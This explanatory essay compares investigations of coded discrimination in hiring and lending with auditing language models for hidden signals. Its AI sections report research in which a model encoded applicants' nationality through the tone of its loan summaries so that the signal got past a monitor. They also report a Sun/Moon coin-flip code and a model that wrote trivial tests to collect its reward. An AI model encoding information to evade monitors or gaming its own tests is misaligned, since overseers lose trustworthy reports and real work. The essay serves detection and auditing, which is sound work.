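# What audits for coded discrimination can teach the detection of hidden signals in AI outputs

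## What is a coded signal, and what would an audit have to show?

A coded signal is a mark, word or pattern that looks innocuous but gives certain readers information the text does not openly state. Employers, staffing agencies and lenders have used such signals to keep track of race, sex or age where the law forbids them to act on it, and investigators have developed several ways of detecting the signals. Large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, can also produce text that carries hidden information. The investigators' methods are a natural starting point for detecting it, although some rely on evidence a model does not have, such as an office memo explaining the code.

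In the late 1980s, a memo at Interplace, a Los Angeles staffing agency, told workers to write "Talk to Mary; Suite 20-35" on a job order when the employer wanted only white people aged 20 to 35, according to court filings described in the Los Angeles Times' *COVERT BIAS*. Lawyers for the agency's parent company denied any discrimination, and Interplace later agreed to pay $2 million, Time reported.

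The machine example comes from *MONA*, in which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a Google model to summarise invented loan applications and then accept or reject each one from its own summary. In their data, the rewarded decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the model's summary did not mention nationality and described "a very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English teacher with an otherwise identical application, the summary also did not mention nationality, but it described the same figures as an "extremely low margin" that "needs careful consideration".

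Race, age and nationality are protected attributes in these two cases, meaning characteristics on which a decision must not depend. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) tells staffing agencies that they may not even accept a job order that specifies race, sex or an age over 40.

The sender is the person or model that produces the signal, and the receiver is the one that acts on it. At a staffing agency, the sender might be the worker who takes the employer's call and writes up the order, and the receiver might be a colleague who picks the candidates. In the loan experiment, one model fills both roles. It writes the summary, then makes the decision without access to the original application.

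A proxy is a permitted piece of information that correlates with a protected attribute, such as a name or a postcode. "Mary" on the job order is not a proxy, because the word had nothing to do with race until the memo gave it that meaning. In the loan data, cash flow is a proxy. Farquhar and colleagues labelled each application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" if not, flipped 30% of the labels at random, and then assigned nationality to match the label. Guessing "Welsh" for any applicant with more income than expenses will therefore be right about 70% of the time. Cash flow is also what a fair lender ought to look at, and this overlap is a common difficulty with proxies.

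A code is private if only a reader who knows the convention can use it, as with "Talk to Mary", and public if any capable reader can pick it up, as with the colder tone for English applicants. A code can change from one kind to the other. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to a separate model without the loan training, it at first did nearly as well as the trained model. Later in training the trained model pulled ahead, which suggests that by then it was using something in the summaries that the separate model could not.

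### Three claims an audit can test

An auditor who suspects a coded signal could be trying to establish any of the following, and it is easy to run them together.

1. The decision depends on the attribute. Change the applicant's race or nationality, leave everything else alone, and the outcome changes at least some of the time.
2. The document carries the attribute. Someone who has only the document can guess the attribute better than chance.
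3. A particular mark carries the attribute by design. The auditor can point to the phrase or the dot, say what it stands for, and show that it is there to convey that.

A loan decision can depend on race even when the paperwork doesn't show it. The FDIC's *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2025), a manual for American bank examiners, gives an example. A lender finds a court judgment in a white couple's credit report, discusses it with them, learns that it no longer stands and grants the loan. The same lender finds adverse information about a minority couple and turns them down without asking about it. The minority couple's file records only an ordinary credit reason for the denial.

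Each of the other claims can also be true without the rest. A neutral loan summary that reports income and expenses still carries some information about nationality because of the 70% correlation. Former employees of another agency told the Los Angeles Times that black job seekers' applications were marked with a black dot. A clerk could make such marks even if the recruiter never looked at them.

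| Case | Does the decision depend on the attribute? | Does the document carry it? | Does a mark carry it by design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender helps one couple fix a credit problem and not the other | Yes | No | No |
| Neutral loan summary reports income and expenses | No | Yes, through a proxy | No |
| Clerk adds a coded dot that nobody acts on | No | Only for readers who know the code | Yes |
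| Trained model writes colder summaries for English applicants | Yes | Yes, through tone | Open to argument |
| Agency fills a "Talk to Mary" order as the memo instructs | Yes | Only for readers who know the code | Yes |

If a dot on a document encodes race, the document does too. But an auditor who doesn't know about the dots, and who tests whether outsiders can guess race from the file, will find nothing, so the proof has to come from other evidence.

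The claim an auditor needs to prove depends partly on the law. The FDIC manual counts different treatment on a prohibited basis as discrimination even without proof of prejudice or conscious intention. It also counts a lender's stated preference against a group as a violation, even if the lender never acts on it. US credit law now requires more proof when the criteria look neutral. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer credit, removed the older test, under which a harmful effect could be enough to show discrimination. The new text, quoted in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, covers such criteria only where they "function as proxies for protected characteristics designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming a group. That is close to the claim that a mark carries the attribute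 by design, which is the hardest of the three claims to prove.

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, contends that the change contradicts fifty years of consistent interpretation. It represents the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced the lawsuit in October. The bureau maintains that the statute never covered unintended effects.

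Human auditors use three kinds of method. In a paired test, two people matched on everything except one attribute apply to the same lender or employer, and the auditor compares how they are treated. In a correspondence study, researchers send out fictitious applications and randomly assign the names or details that signal the attribute. These two methods test whether the decision depends on the attribute. Neither requires reading the lender's or employer's files, so they can expose the effect of a code nobody has deciphered, but they cannot identify the code.

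Forensic record analysis works from existing files, notes and outcomes. It is the method for finding the mark and showing what it was for, sometimes through a memo or a confession. According to the EEOC, the general manager of a residential facility called Georgetowne Place admitted to race-coding job applications. Records can also help show that decisions depend on an attribute, if the auditor compares the outcomes of similar applicants. But nobody has assigned the attribute at random, so the applicants may differ in ways the files leave out. Record analysts mostly check whether a document carries the attribute as a step toward another finding. This check matters more in its own right with a language model, because the next decision-maker may see only the model's summary.

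### How a language model produces text

A language model estimates what is likely to come next in a text, starting from a prompt that the user supplies. The program splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) gives the typical vocabulary size as about 100,000 tokens. The program turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, which update each list using information from the tokens before it. It then calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

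The model's activations are the numbers it computes along the way. The word "Welsh" feeds into the calculation of every later word, so it can change how likely the model is to choose a warm phrase over a cold one, unless training has removed its influence. Training is the stage that determines how the model calculates. The loan experiment used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces text, a scoring rule grades the result, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely.

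Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are ordinary output that becomes part of the input for the answer. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a message from the model to itself. Developers monitor the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, which is useful, but like the loan summary, it need not be a faithful account of the calculation behind the answer. Activations are a different kind of evidence. An auditor of a staffing agency can read the files and question the clerk, while someone with full access to a model has something more like a complete recording of the clerk's brain, in a notation that nobody reads fluently.

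### Steganography and other hidden signals

Steganography means hiding a message in an ordinary-looking carrier so that an observer does not notice it. Cryptography makes a message hard to read but does not conceal that it exists. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* illustrates steganography with the comic book *Asterix in Britain*, in which a barrel of magic potion is smuggled among barrels of Gaulish wine. Researchers usually start from a scenario that Simmons set out in 1984, in which prisoners plan an escape through messages that a warden reads.

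Researchers disagree about what counts as steganography. Farquhar and colleagues call the slanted loan summaries steganographic because information about nationality got past an automated monitor that was looking for it. Anwar and colleagues reserve the term for text that helps the receiver more than it helps a reader of similar ability who does not know the code. They trained a different model on a version of the loan task and found that an outside model could use the slanted tone just as well, so by their definition the tone was an encoding but not steganography. For an auditor, the label matters less than whether the code is public or private, because a second reader can pick up a public code but may get nothing from a private one.

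Hidden signals in a model's text also differ in how they arise. In the simplest case, the model accidentally leaks an attribute of the person it describes. For example, a model that summarises CVs might write slightly more warmly about one group because the human prose in its training data did. It would have had no reward for doing so, and perhaps no later decision would use the difference.

A learned code arises when training rewards a result that the hidden information helps to produce, as in the loan summaries. Anwar and colleagues deliberately created a starker example by training a model that tracks coin flips to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. As with "Talk to Mary", an outsider would have to work out the convention.

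In the remaining kind, an undisclosed aim shapes the text, which may contain no protected attribute or message. Farquhar and colleagues had a model write tests for a computer program and then write the program, with a reward for passing its own tests. Asked for a program that sorts a list, the model wrote the same test ten times, each time using a list that was already in order. It then submitted a program that returned the list unchanged. Each test is correct, but the choice of tests makes sense only as a way to earn the reward without doing the work.

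None of this requires the model to intend anything, and the loan experiment is a good warning against assuming that it does. The monitor was meant to penalise any mention of nationality, but in one run Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so that training rewarded the model for discussing it. The model still left nationality out of its summaries and encoded it in the wording, much as it did when mentions were penalised. They explain that the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. Their own account is roughly that the penalty taught the model to convey nationality through tone, but if the model already avoided mentioning it, the penalty had little to do with the concealment, and an auditor who inferred a motive to evade the monitor would have been wrong.

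Odd-looking text is also a poor guide to motive. Anwar and colleagues reproduce some strangely worded reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at encoding. Their own measure can show that the receiver extracts more information from a text than an outside reader does, but not whether the sender hid something or the outside reader was less able. They suggest trying several outside readers of varying ability, since a gap that persists with very capable readers is harder to explain by lack of skill.

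For a model, "by design" could mean that a person designed the signal, as with Sun and Moon. The evidence may then be in the prompt or the training data, much as it was in Interplace's memo. If nobody designed the signal, an auditor can still ask whether it is there because of what it does for the receiver. Farquhar and colleagues ran a version of the loan training in which the reward for the final decision no longer influenced how the model wrote its summaries. The summaries stayed neutral, and changing an applicant's nationality no longer affected the decision. This is decent evidence that the slant had developed because it led to reward later, but it doesn't show whether the model intended it.

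## How were secret codes in hiring records exposed?

Secret hiring codes have mostly come to light because someone who could read them disclosed them. The people harmed by a code have little chance of noticing it, since job seekers never see the job order and, as the Los Angeles Times pointed out, may get a placement without learning that a better one went to someone else. Officials therefore depend on the agencies' own staff to report the codes. But Carol Schiller, a regional administrator for California's fair employment commission, told the paper that even people who leave an agency keep quiet for fear that the industry will blackball them.

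### Codes that insiders explained

In April 1989, the San Francisco Chronicle described the coding system at Interplace, the Los Angeles agency behind "Talk to Mary", and the EEOC started investigating in response. Four former employees of Interplace and a sister company gave first-hand accounts. One of them, a translator named Lisa Sugimura, supplied the full code. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, later printed it in a footnote to its ruling in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Recruit U.S.A., Inc* (1991).

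The code used names to indicate race and sex. Mary stood for white candidates, Maryanne for black ones, Maria for Hispanic ones and Mariko for Japanese ones, while Adam and Eve stood for men and women. "Floor 40" meant someone in their forties, and "Do not talk to Mariko" meant that the client refused Japanese candidates. Staff could also rank a client's preferences. If the client wanted a man, ideally white or Japanese but possibly Hispanic, the order would read "Talk to Mary or Mariko", "See Adam", "Also meet with Maria".

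An outsider with a stack of these orders could probably have guessed some of the codes. Adam and Eve suggest men and women, and Mariko is a Japanese name. But a reader couldn't tell from the names alone whether Mary or Maryanne meant white, and each line on its own looks like an ordinary office note. A suspicious auditor might have learned more by checking whether anyone called Mary worked in the building.

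Sugimura also swore that managers had someone tell her to erase all the race-coding data from the computer because they expected an investigation. The EEOC took her statement to a judge on 30 May 1989 without warning the companies, and the judge barred the companies the same day from destroying, altering or exporting their records. A longer-lasting order in June covered job orders, applications, rejection letters and the coding system, "if any". The companies objected that the order covered thousands of documents, although the EEOC had only a few specific incidents to investigate. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that nobody can be expected to find discrimination against a whole group in the files of one or two people. By then the parties had settled, so the case ended without a ruling on what the code meant or how often staff had used it.

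Some agencies seem to have prepared for investigations. Former employees of Persona, the agency that allegedly put black dots on applications, told the Los Angeles Times that staff also described each job seeker's appearance on a gummed note, which they could peel off and throw away. Persona's president denied that the company intended to discriminate, but conceded that some employees might have made secret notes.

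Ana Lopez-Rodriguez, who worked at the Ohio temporary-work agency Area Temps, told the EEOC's commissioners that the company wanted her to destroy its coded cards before investigators visited. She left them in her Rolodex, and the company fired her, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Employers Still Barring Large Groups of People from Jobs Based on Race*. The EEOC said that the agency called young white men "hockey players", white women "figure skaters", black men "basketball players", young black women "chocolate cupcakes", and women in general "small hands". Ohio Employer Law Blog's *A chocolate cupcake by any other name…* (2010) adds that the agency allegedly attached cards with these phrases to the applications it sent to employers.

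This was a poor code compared with Interplace's names. It relied on stereotypes that most American readers would recognise, so it was almost public from the start. A warehouse also has no need for figure skaters, which made the wording suspicious.

In *EEOC v. Area Temps, Inc* (2010), a settlement in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, Area Temps agreed to pay $650,000 without admitting a violation. The terms suggest what the EEOC thought it would need to catch another code. An outside organisation had to pose as a client at least five times, unannounced, and ask for workers of a particular race, sex, national origin or age. Staff could no longer use photographs to choose whom to send. The company had to keep its Rolodexes and job orders, and it had to record every new applicant's race, sex and date of birth in a database.

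That last requirement differs from secretly recording race in who could read the record and what they could do with it. Under the settlement, only staff with a legitimate need would have access to the database, while the EEOC would receive the placement figures and could compare them by group. Recording race openly makes an agency easier to audit than keeping no record at all.

In Tulsa, a document explained the code but did not show how much it had been used. Amanda Long, who had taken job orders at a temporary-work agency called Stand-By Personnel, sued it for discrimination in 2012. Oklahoma Watch reported that the court files in her case included a coding sheet, on which a solid dot meant a black applicant, a circle a Hispanic one and an "x" an American Indian. Some of the job orders explicitly excluded women, with one reading "Men only" and another "No women".

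Stand-By accused Long of stealing the documents and asked the judge to exclude them and have them destroyed. The judge did not exclude them, but ordered Long to return or destroy any originals and to show the documents only to her lawyer. Copies later entered the record as part of a deposition. The company settled without admitting wrongdoing, and five job applicants then sued, citing the same documents.

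The owner, Mark Morris, told Oklahoma Watch that the documents were authentic. He said a manager had invented the code without informing her superiors, that it lasted about a week, and that staff had probably marked about 20 applications. The agency handled about 120 applications a week, so by his figures roughly one in six received a mark while the code was in use. Morris also said that discriminatory orders affected far less than 1% of jobs. Both could be true, because a week is a small part of several years' business. A lawyer for the five applicants disputed that the practice was rare. The coding sheet can't settle the dispute because it explains what a dot meant without showing how many applications received one.

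A code can also be a mark that hardly looks like writing. Steve Watkins named his book about the American restaurant chain Shoney's, *The Black O* (1997), after the practice of filling in the "O" in the company's name on an application to show that the applicant was black. In 1989, nine former employees or applicants led a class action against the chain. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Haynes v. Shoney's Inc*, they alleged that it refused to hire black workers or kept them in jobs away from customers. Shoney's agreed to pay $132.5 million, but the settlement also covered claims about promotion, dismissal and harassment, so its size is weak evidence of how much the mark itself mattered.

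### "BBR" and the innocent explanation

The American cases above were settled, except for the applicants' suit in Tulsa, which was still undecided when journalists described it. A French court, however, had to decide what a code meant. In 2000 Garnier, a brand of the cosmetics group L'Oréal, wanted about 300 hostesses to promote its Fructis Style hair products in supermarkets. It hired Districom, a promotions company almost wholly owned by the Adecco group. Districom used its own pool of workers and also asked Adecco's temporary-work business for recruits. On 12 July, Districom's deputy general manager had a handwritten profile sent to Adecco for events in September: young woman, 18 to 22, maximum size 40, "BBR".

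The letters BBR stand for *bleu, blanc, rouge*, the colours of the French flag. According to AFP's *L'Oreal subsidiary cleared of 'racist' hiring tactics* (2006), the defendants insisted that the letters meant only a good command of French, and the trial court acquitted them all. Reuters' *Cosmetics firm Garnier cleared of racial bias* (2006) reported that the court cited a lack of evidence.

The appeal judges reversed that result a year later and explained their reasons at length in the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Adecco travail temporaire, Laboratoires Garnier et a* (2007). They started with copies of documents, including the July profile, that a former Districom inspector in charge of carrying out the recruitment had sent to the anti-racism group SOS Racisme in April 2001. SOS Racisme went to the labour inspectorate, which alerted prosecutors. Without those copies there would probably have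 been no case, since the Adecco recruiter who received the profile told a labour inspector that she did not remember it.

Districom had dismissed the inspector in January 2001, and the defence argued that she bore a grudge and had changed her story. The judges answered that parts of her account had stayed the same and that other people supported it. Several Districom employees told police that they knew of a need to recruit selectively for the Garnier campaign. One, who still worked there when she gave her statement, said that the abbreviation was well known and that the company had passed over experienced hostesses because they were black. Some of this evidence was second-hand. The operations manager called discrimination through BBR "a reality" but had never seen the letters written down.

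The evidence from Adecco was more direct. A former employee said that staff had to mark the file of a person of colour with a sign such as "NBBR", even if the person was French. Another, who had recruited for two Adecco branches near Paris, wrote that BBR was for clients who wanted "no blacks, no Arabs". His statement is dated 12 June 2006, eleven days after the acquittal, so the appeal judges had some material that the trial court did not. There was also an audit that Adecco itself had commissioned, published in January 2001, which found that BBR was in use across the company in 2000. (A separate prosecution concerned Adecco files in Paris on which "PR4" marked black temporary workers. A court convicted the company in that case in 2024.)

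The judges then tested the innocent explanation offered by Districom's deputy manager, who admitted writing "BBR" but said it mainly concerned the need to speak French well. The general profile for the campaign already listed good spoken French, so on her explanation "BBR" was redundant. This argument is not conclusive on its own, because people often repeat themselves in instructions, but it is stronger alongside the testimony about "NBBR". If staff put that mark on the files of French people because of their colour, then "BBR" referred to neither language nor citizenship.

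In late 2000 Districom put together albums of possible hostesses for the next year's campaign. Of the 357 photographs, two showed black women and fewer than twenty showed women of North African origin. Garnier's representative told police that the number of candidates with the desired profile had come as a surprise. Yet many of the women were over thirty and well above size 40, so they did not fit the official written profile. The judges found the remark easier to understand if the desired profile referred to origin rather than age and size.

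The judges also looked at whom the companies had hired. They had to work from names because the companies had not produced the photographs of recruits that the labour inspector had asked for. Of the 39 hostesses recruited for the September events in Carrefour supermarkets, two had names that sounded non-European, compared with close to 50% in another campaign, for hair colouring.

The case against Adecco was weaker than the case against Districom. Adecco argued that nobody had shown that its recruiter passed "BBR" on to the local branches, and that the forms it sent them contained no discriminatory criterion. The judges relied instead on the recruiter's role, the audit, the names of the people hired, and a manager's admission to the labour inspector that Adecco knew Garnier "could play a discriminatory role". This is reasonable evidence that the company understood the instruction, though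 it is less clear how it was passed on.

The judges convicted the deputy manager and all three companies of making a job offer subject to a discriminatory condition. Prosecutors had charged them with refusing to hire someone because of her origin, but that offence requires an identified victim, and the file did not identify any woman whom the companies had rejected for that reason. Under the related offence, the prosecution could prove what the mark was for without proving that any particular woman had been rejected because of it. The deputy manager received a three-month suspended sentence, and each company was fined €30,000. In a note printed with the judgment, the lawyer Paul Riandey regretted the change of offence because it suggested that the policy had no real victims, although the judges' own findings indicated that it did.

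On 23 June 2009, the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases, rejected the challenge to the new offence because the parties had already argued about it at trial and the appeal judges had invited them to address it again. But it quashed the part of the judgment that had accepted SOS Racisme as a civil party, because the appeal judges had not answered the defence's objections on that point, as Dalloz Actualité's *Conditions de la requalification* (2009) explains. The convictions therefore became final while the question of damages went back to Paris, consistent with CosmeticsDesign's *L'Oreal found guilty of racist recruitment* (2009).

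### Two recruits out of 39

The appeal judges listed the recruits' names as one clue among several and did no calculation, but their figures allow one. Suppose half of the women available for this work had non-European-sounding names and recruiters ignored names. The chance that two or fewer of the 39 places would go to women with such names would then be the same as the chance of getting two or fewer heads in 39 coin tosses.

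There are 2³⁹ possible sequences of 39 tosses, about 550 billion, and all are equally likely. One sequence has no heads, 39 have exactly one, and 741 have exactly two (39 × 38 ÷ 2, the number of ways to pick two tosses out of 39), for a total of 781. The probability of getting at most two heads is therefore 781 ÷ 2³⁹, or about 1.4 in a billion. Recruiters who ignored names would have hired, on average, 19 or 20 women with non-European-sounding names.

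This is a binomial test. It applies when each outcome can go one of two ways, the probability is the same every time, and no outcome influences another. If the share of non-European-sounding names in the pool is *p*, the chance of two or fewer among 39 recruits is

(1 − *p*)³⁹ + 39*p*(1 − *p*)³⁸ + 741*p*²(1 − *p*)³⁷

The three terms are the chances of getting none, one and two. The result depends heavily on *p*:

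| Share of non-European-sounding names in the pool | Chance of two or fewer among 39 recruits |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in 700 million |
| 40% | About 1 in 1.3 million |
| 25% | About 1 in 770 |
| 20% | About 1 in 105 |
| 10% | About 1 in 4 |

The case against chance therefore depends almost entirely on whether the hair-colouring campaign was a fair comparison. If it recruited in the same towns, at similar times and from similar women, the right figure is close to 50%, and chance is not a serious explanation. If it recruited mainly in the Paris suburbs while the September events were spread across the country, the right figure might be much lower, and at 10%, two recruits out of 39 would be unremarkable. The judgment doesn't say where the hair-colouring hostesses worked.

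It also doesn't give the size of that campaign, and the calculation treats 50% as exact. If the campaign had employed only 20 women, ten of them with non-European-sounding names, the probability of a split this lopsided would be about 1 in 7,800 under Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in both campaigns. That is still strong evidence, but much weaker than one in a billion.

The test also assumes that each hire was independent of the others, which is often untrue of temporary work. The Districom operations manager told police that he had been able to get work for his sister and for women from his neighbourhood. People recruited this way tend to come from similar backgrounds, so 39 hires may contain less information than 39 coin tosses. As a rough check, we can treat them as only 20 independent choices, one of which went to a woman with a non-European-sounding name. At a 50% rate,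 the chance of one or none is about 1 in 50,000. Clustering therefore weakens the result but doesn't make the innocent explanation plausible, provided the comparison campaign was fair.

Even if the figure of 1.4 in a billion is correct, it is the probability of a result this extreme if the recruiters had ignored names and half the pool had non-European names, not the probability that they were innocent. Ruling out chance would still leave other possible causes, such as a difference in who applied. The Garnier campaign itself may have offered a better comparison, because recruiters had filled the May and June sessions from the general profile, before anyone wrote "BBR" on the September one. The product and the companies were the same, so a sharp drop in the share of recruits with non-European names between June and September would have been hard to attribute to the pool. The judgment contains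 no figures for this comparison.

### What can show the meaning of a code

Four kinds of evidence help show what a code means: an insider's account, a key document, signs that the innocent reading is wrong, and the code's effect on the people who read it. Each has a different weakness, so they are much more convincing together than alone.

An insider can explain what a code means, but the accused company can deny it. Audrey Quintero, a trainee at an agency called Temporaries Inc., told the Los Angeles Times that her trainer had explained such a code to her. If a client wanted only men, staff were to fill in the "male" part of the form under "Appropriate Dress", and a request for "the highest-qualified candidate", which looks innocent in a job order, meant whites only. The agency's lawyers called the charges "a figment of this woman's imagination", and if she had no documents, it was her word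 against theirs. The Cour d'appel de Paris gave extra weight to witnesses who still worked for the companies when they testified, presumably because they had more to lose by speaking.

A written key to a code, such as Interplace's memo or Stand-By's coding sheet, is much harder to explain away because it does not depend on anyone's memory or motives. It shows what a mark was supposed to mean, but not whether staff used the mark or whether anybody acted on it. Morris could therefore accept that the coding sheet was genuine and still dispute its importance. Such documents are also rare. The French judges remarked that discriminatory practices seldom leave a written trace, and in the American cases the people who ran the code were often able to destroy the documents that explained it.

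An auditor can test a harmless explanation against the defendant's own papers by working out what else should be true if it were correct. If "BBR" meant fluent French, it should not have appeared in a profile that already asked for fluency, and a fluent French speaker should never have been marked "NBBR". If either prediction fails, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. This test can't establish what the code did mean, so the judges still needed the witnesses.

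A code's effect on its readers can be visible even when nobody talks and no key survives, but it is the hardest evidence to tie to a particular mark. In the Garnier case, the former inspector said that her superior had been rejecting foreign-sounding names on sight, under pressure from Garnier's representative. If she is right, spoken instructions could have produced the September hiring pattern even without the letters on the July profile. The recruits' names are therefore stronger evidence that someone selected by origin than that the recruiters learned to do so from "BBR".

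With a language model, the nearest thing to an insider is an engineer who worked on its training, or the model itself if an auditor can get it to disclose its aims, though neither may be able to explain a code that arose during training. The key document would be a prompt, a set of training examples or a scoring rule that links the mark to its meaning, but it may not exist if nobody designed the code. An innocent explanation is often easier to test than it was in Paris. The Welsh and English teachers in the loan experiment had identical finances, so their finances can't explain why the model's summaries differed. An auditor can also isolate a phrase's effect on the reader more easily, by changing only that phrase in a summary and running the decision again. Nobody could rerun Adecco's July 2000 recruitment with the three letters removed from the profile.

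## What can statistics on lending and hiring records show when the code is unknown?

An auditor who has neither an informant nor a key can still look for a code's effect by comparing outcomes for similar people from different groups. American bank examiners do this with loan files, using a method called comparative file review. The method comes from the FDIC's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, which five federal agencies issued in 2009. Rata Associates' *Comparative File Review vs Matched-Pair Testing* (2026), a guide from a compliance vendor, still treats it as current. Examiners don't need a theory of how the lender kept track of race, because a loan officer who put dots on the files and one who remembered the applicants' faces could leave the same pattern of decisions.

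### Comparing individual files

The examiner first chooses one loan product, market, office and period, and one protected group to compare with one control group. For example, the examiner might compare black people (the protected group) with white people (the control group) who applied for home loans at a single branch last year.

The examiner then draws a sample of black applicants whom the branch turned down and a sample of white applicants whom it approved. At a lender with more than 150 such denials and 250 such approvals, the examiner samples 75 to 150 denied files and 100 to 300 approved ones. The examiner need not attempt the comparison if there are fewer than five denials or 20 approvals.

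Only marginal applicants, those who were neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, stay in the sample, and the agencies have found that discrimination is more likely among them. For example, a denial is marginal if the applicant narrowly missed the requirement or if the lender rejected the file faster than the stated reason would normally allow. Even an applicant with debt payments at 50% of income, against a guideline of 36%, can be marginal if the application lists savings that could pay off enough debt to meet the guideline. An approval is marginal if the applicant barely qualified or the lender waived a rule.

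For each stated reason for denial, the examiner ranks the denied applicants by how close they came to qualifying. The closest one is the benchmark. An approved white applicant who was no stronger than the benchmark is an "overlap", which the lender has to explain.

The ranking has to account for any help the lender gave. Suppose it approved a white applicant with debt payments at 42% of income, but only after counting short-term overtime pay. It turned down a black applicant at 46% without counting overtime, which would have lowered the figure to 41%. The examiner uses 41% for the black applicant, so the white applicant, approved at 42%, becomes an overlap.

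Lenders tend to offer a few standard explanations, and the FDIC procedures tell examiners how to check them. If the lender blames a strict underwriter, it should be able to identify white applicants whom the same underwriter treated strictly. If it says staff didn't know the applicant's race, it has to show that they couldn't have known. Examiners assume they did know if anyone met the applicant in person. The procedures advise scepticism about a "gut feeling" unless the lender can point to a specific fact behind it. The Paris judges applied much the same test to the innocent reading of "BBR".

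A few overlaps prove little by themselves. Any lender whose decisions are slightly erratic will sometimes approve a weak white applicant and deny a stronger black one, and an examiner who looks for such pairs will find some. The obvious check is to look for pairs in the opposite direction, which the procedures allow for, but they leave it to the lender to show that its inconsistencies affected both groups about equally.

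### Estimating the effect of race across many files

A regression uses all the files at once. It estimates how the chance of denial changes with each recorded qualification, and then whether group membership still makes a difference among applicants whose recorded qualifications are the same. A common version, the logit model, has this form:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *cG*

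Here *p* is the probability of denial, the *x*s are qualifications such as the debt ratio, and *G* is 1 for a member of the protected group and 0 for everyone else. The auditor wants to know *c*. If *c* is zero, the model predicts the same probability of denial for group members as for other people with the same qualifications. The same equation works for hiring, with job rejections in place of loan denials, provided the files record what recruiters cared about. The binomial calculation for the Garnier hostesses used no data on individual qualifications.

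The best-known example is *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. National data for 1990 had shown that lenders turned down black and Hispanic mortgage applicants two to three times as often as white ones. Lenders replied that the data left out credit histories, debts and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The economists therefore asked 131 lenders for 38 more pieces of information on every black and Hispanic applicant in the area and on a random sample of 3,300 white applicants. After exclusions, they had 3,062 applications, 722 of them from black or Hispanic people.

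The lenders were partly right, because minority applicants did have weaker credit histories and smaller down payments on average. To see how much these differences mattered, Munnell and colleagues fitted an equation to data on the white applicants alone and used it to predict how the minority applicants would have fared if they had been white.

| Applicants | Denial rate |
|---|---|
| White applicants | 10.3% |
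| Minority applicants, if lenders had treated them like white applicants with the same qualifications | 20.2% |
| Minority applicants, actual | 28.1% |

Qualifications therefore accounted for 9.9 points of the 17.8-point gap, leaving 7.9 points. The American Economic Review published the study in 1996, and the Boston Fed's summary of it (2020) gives nearly the same result, with the gap falling from 18 points to just over 8.

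In the main equation of the 1992 version, the estimate of *c* was 0.68, which roughly doubles the odds of denial. This raises a 1% chance of denial to about 2%, but a 50% chance to about 66%. That fits the file reviewers' focus on marginal cases, although the logit model assumes this pattern rather than finding it in the data. Munnell and colleagues also found that lenders approved 97% of minority applicants with unblemished records. But fewer than one borrower in five had such a record, so lenders had plenty of room for discretion. On average, the equation implied that applicants with typical white qualifications would face a 17% denial rate if black or Hispanic, compared with 11% if white.

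The study also explains why examiners often found nothing. Almost every denied file contained some flaw that could justify the decision, and few lenders had enough minority applicants to show a pattern. Denied minority applicants also had weaker qualifications, on average, than denied white applicants, because more minority applicants had weak files. An examiner who compared only those two groups might have wrongly concluded that lenders were being lenient towards minorities.

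### Could something else explain the gap?

The most common objection to the Boston study is that it left something out. If lenders respond to a factor that the files don't record, and that factor is more common in one group, the regression will attribute its effect to race. In a simple linear model, the size of the error is

(effect of the missing factor on denial) × (difference between the groups in how common it is)

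where the difference is among applicants with the same recorded qualifications. Suppose an unrecorded flaw raises the chance of denial by 30 percentage points. To account for the whole 7.9-point gap, it would have to be about 26 points more common among minority applicants than among white applicants who looked the same on paper. It is hard to think of one such flaw that lenders, underwriters and examiners all failed to mention when the researchers asked what mattered.

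Several smaller factors could add up, though. In 1995 Browne and Tootell, who co-wrote the study, replied that nobody had explained why the individual quirks of minority applications should be worse than those of similar white ones. Their reply is reasonable but not decisive, because a group with weaker recorded credit histories may well have weaker unrecorded ones too.

Adding more variables can also hide discrimination. The survey had asked lenders whether each applicant's credit history met their guidelines, and some critics added the answer to the equation. The race coefficient fell from 0.62 (in the slightly different version that Browne and Tootell used for this comparison) to 0.47. But lenders answered the question after deciding on the loan, and their answers depended partly on race and on the applicant's debt ratio and down payment, which are not part of a credit history. If a lender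 judged minority applicants more harshly, the answer could reflect that, and an equation that treats the answer as a neutral qualification would then hide some of the discrimination.

Discrimination can also distort the qualifications in a file at an earlier stage. If a loan officer coaches only white applicants on filling in the form, their applications will be stronger, and the regression will include the improvement among legitimate differences. The Boston study did not measure coaching, so it could have understated the total effect of race. Omitted variables could have biased its estimate in the opposite direction.

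Other critics pointed to mistakes in the data. Browne and Tootell argued that random errors in the recorded qualifications would not normally bias the estimate for race, but this understates the risk. Noise in a debt ratio makes the ratio look less important than it is, and if the groups differ in their true ratios, some of its effect can be wrongly attributed to race. Their empirical reply is better. The race coefficient stayed at 0.62 when they removed extreme values, and it was 0.55 when they used the data as corrected by David Horne, one of their main critics.

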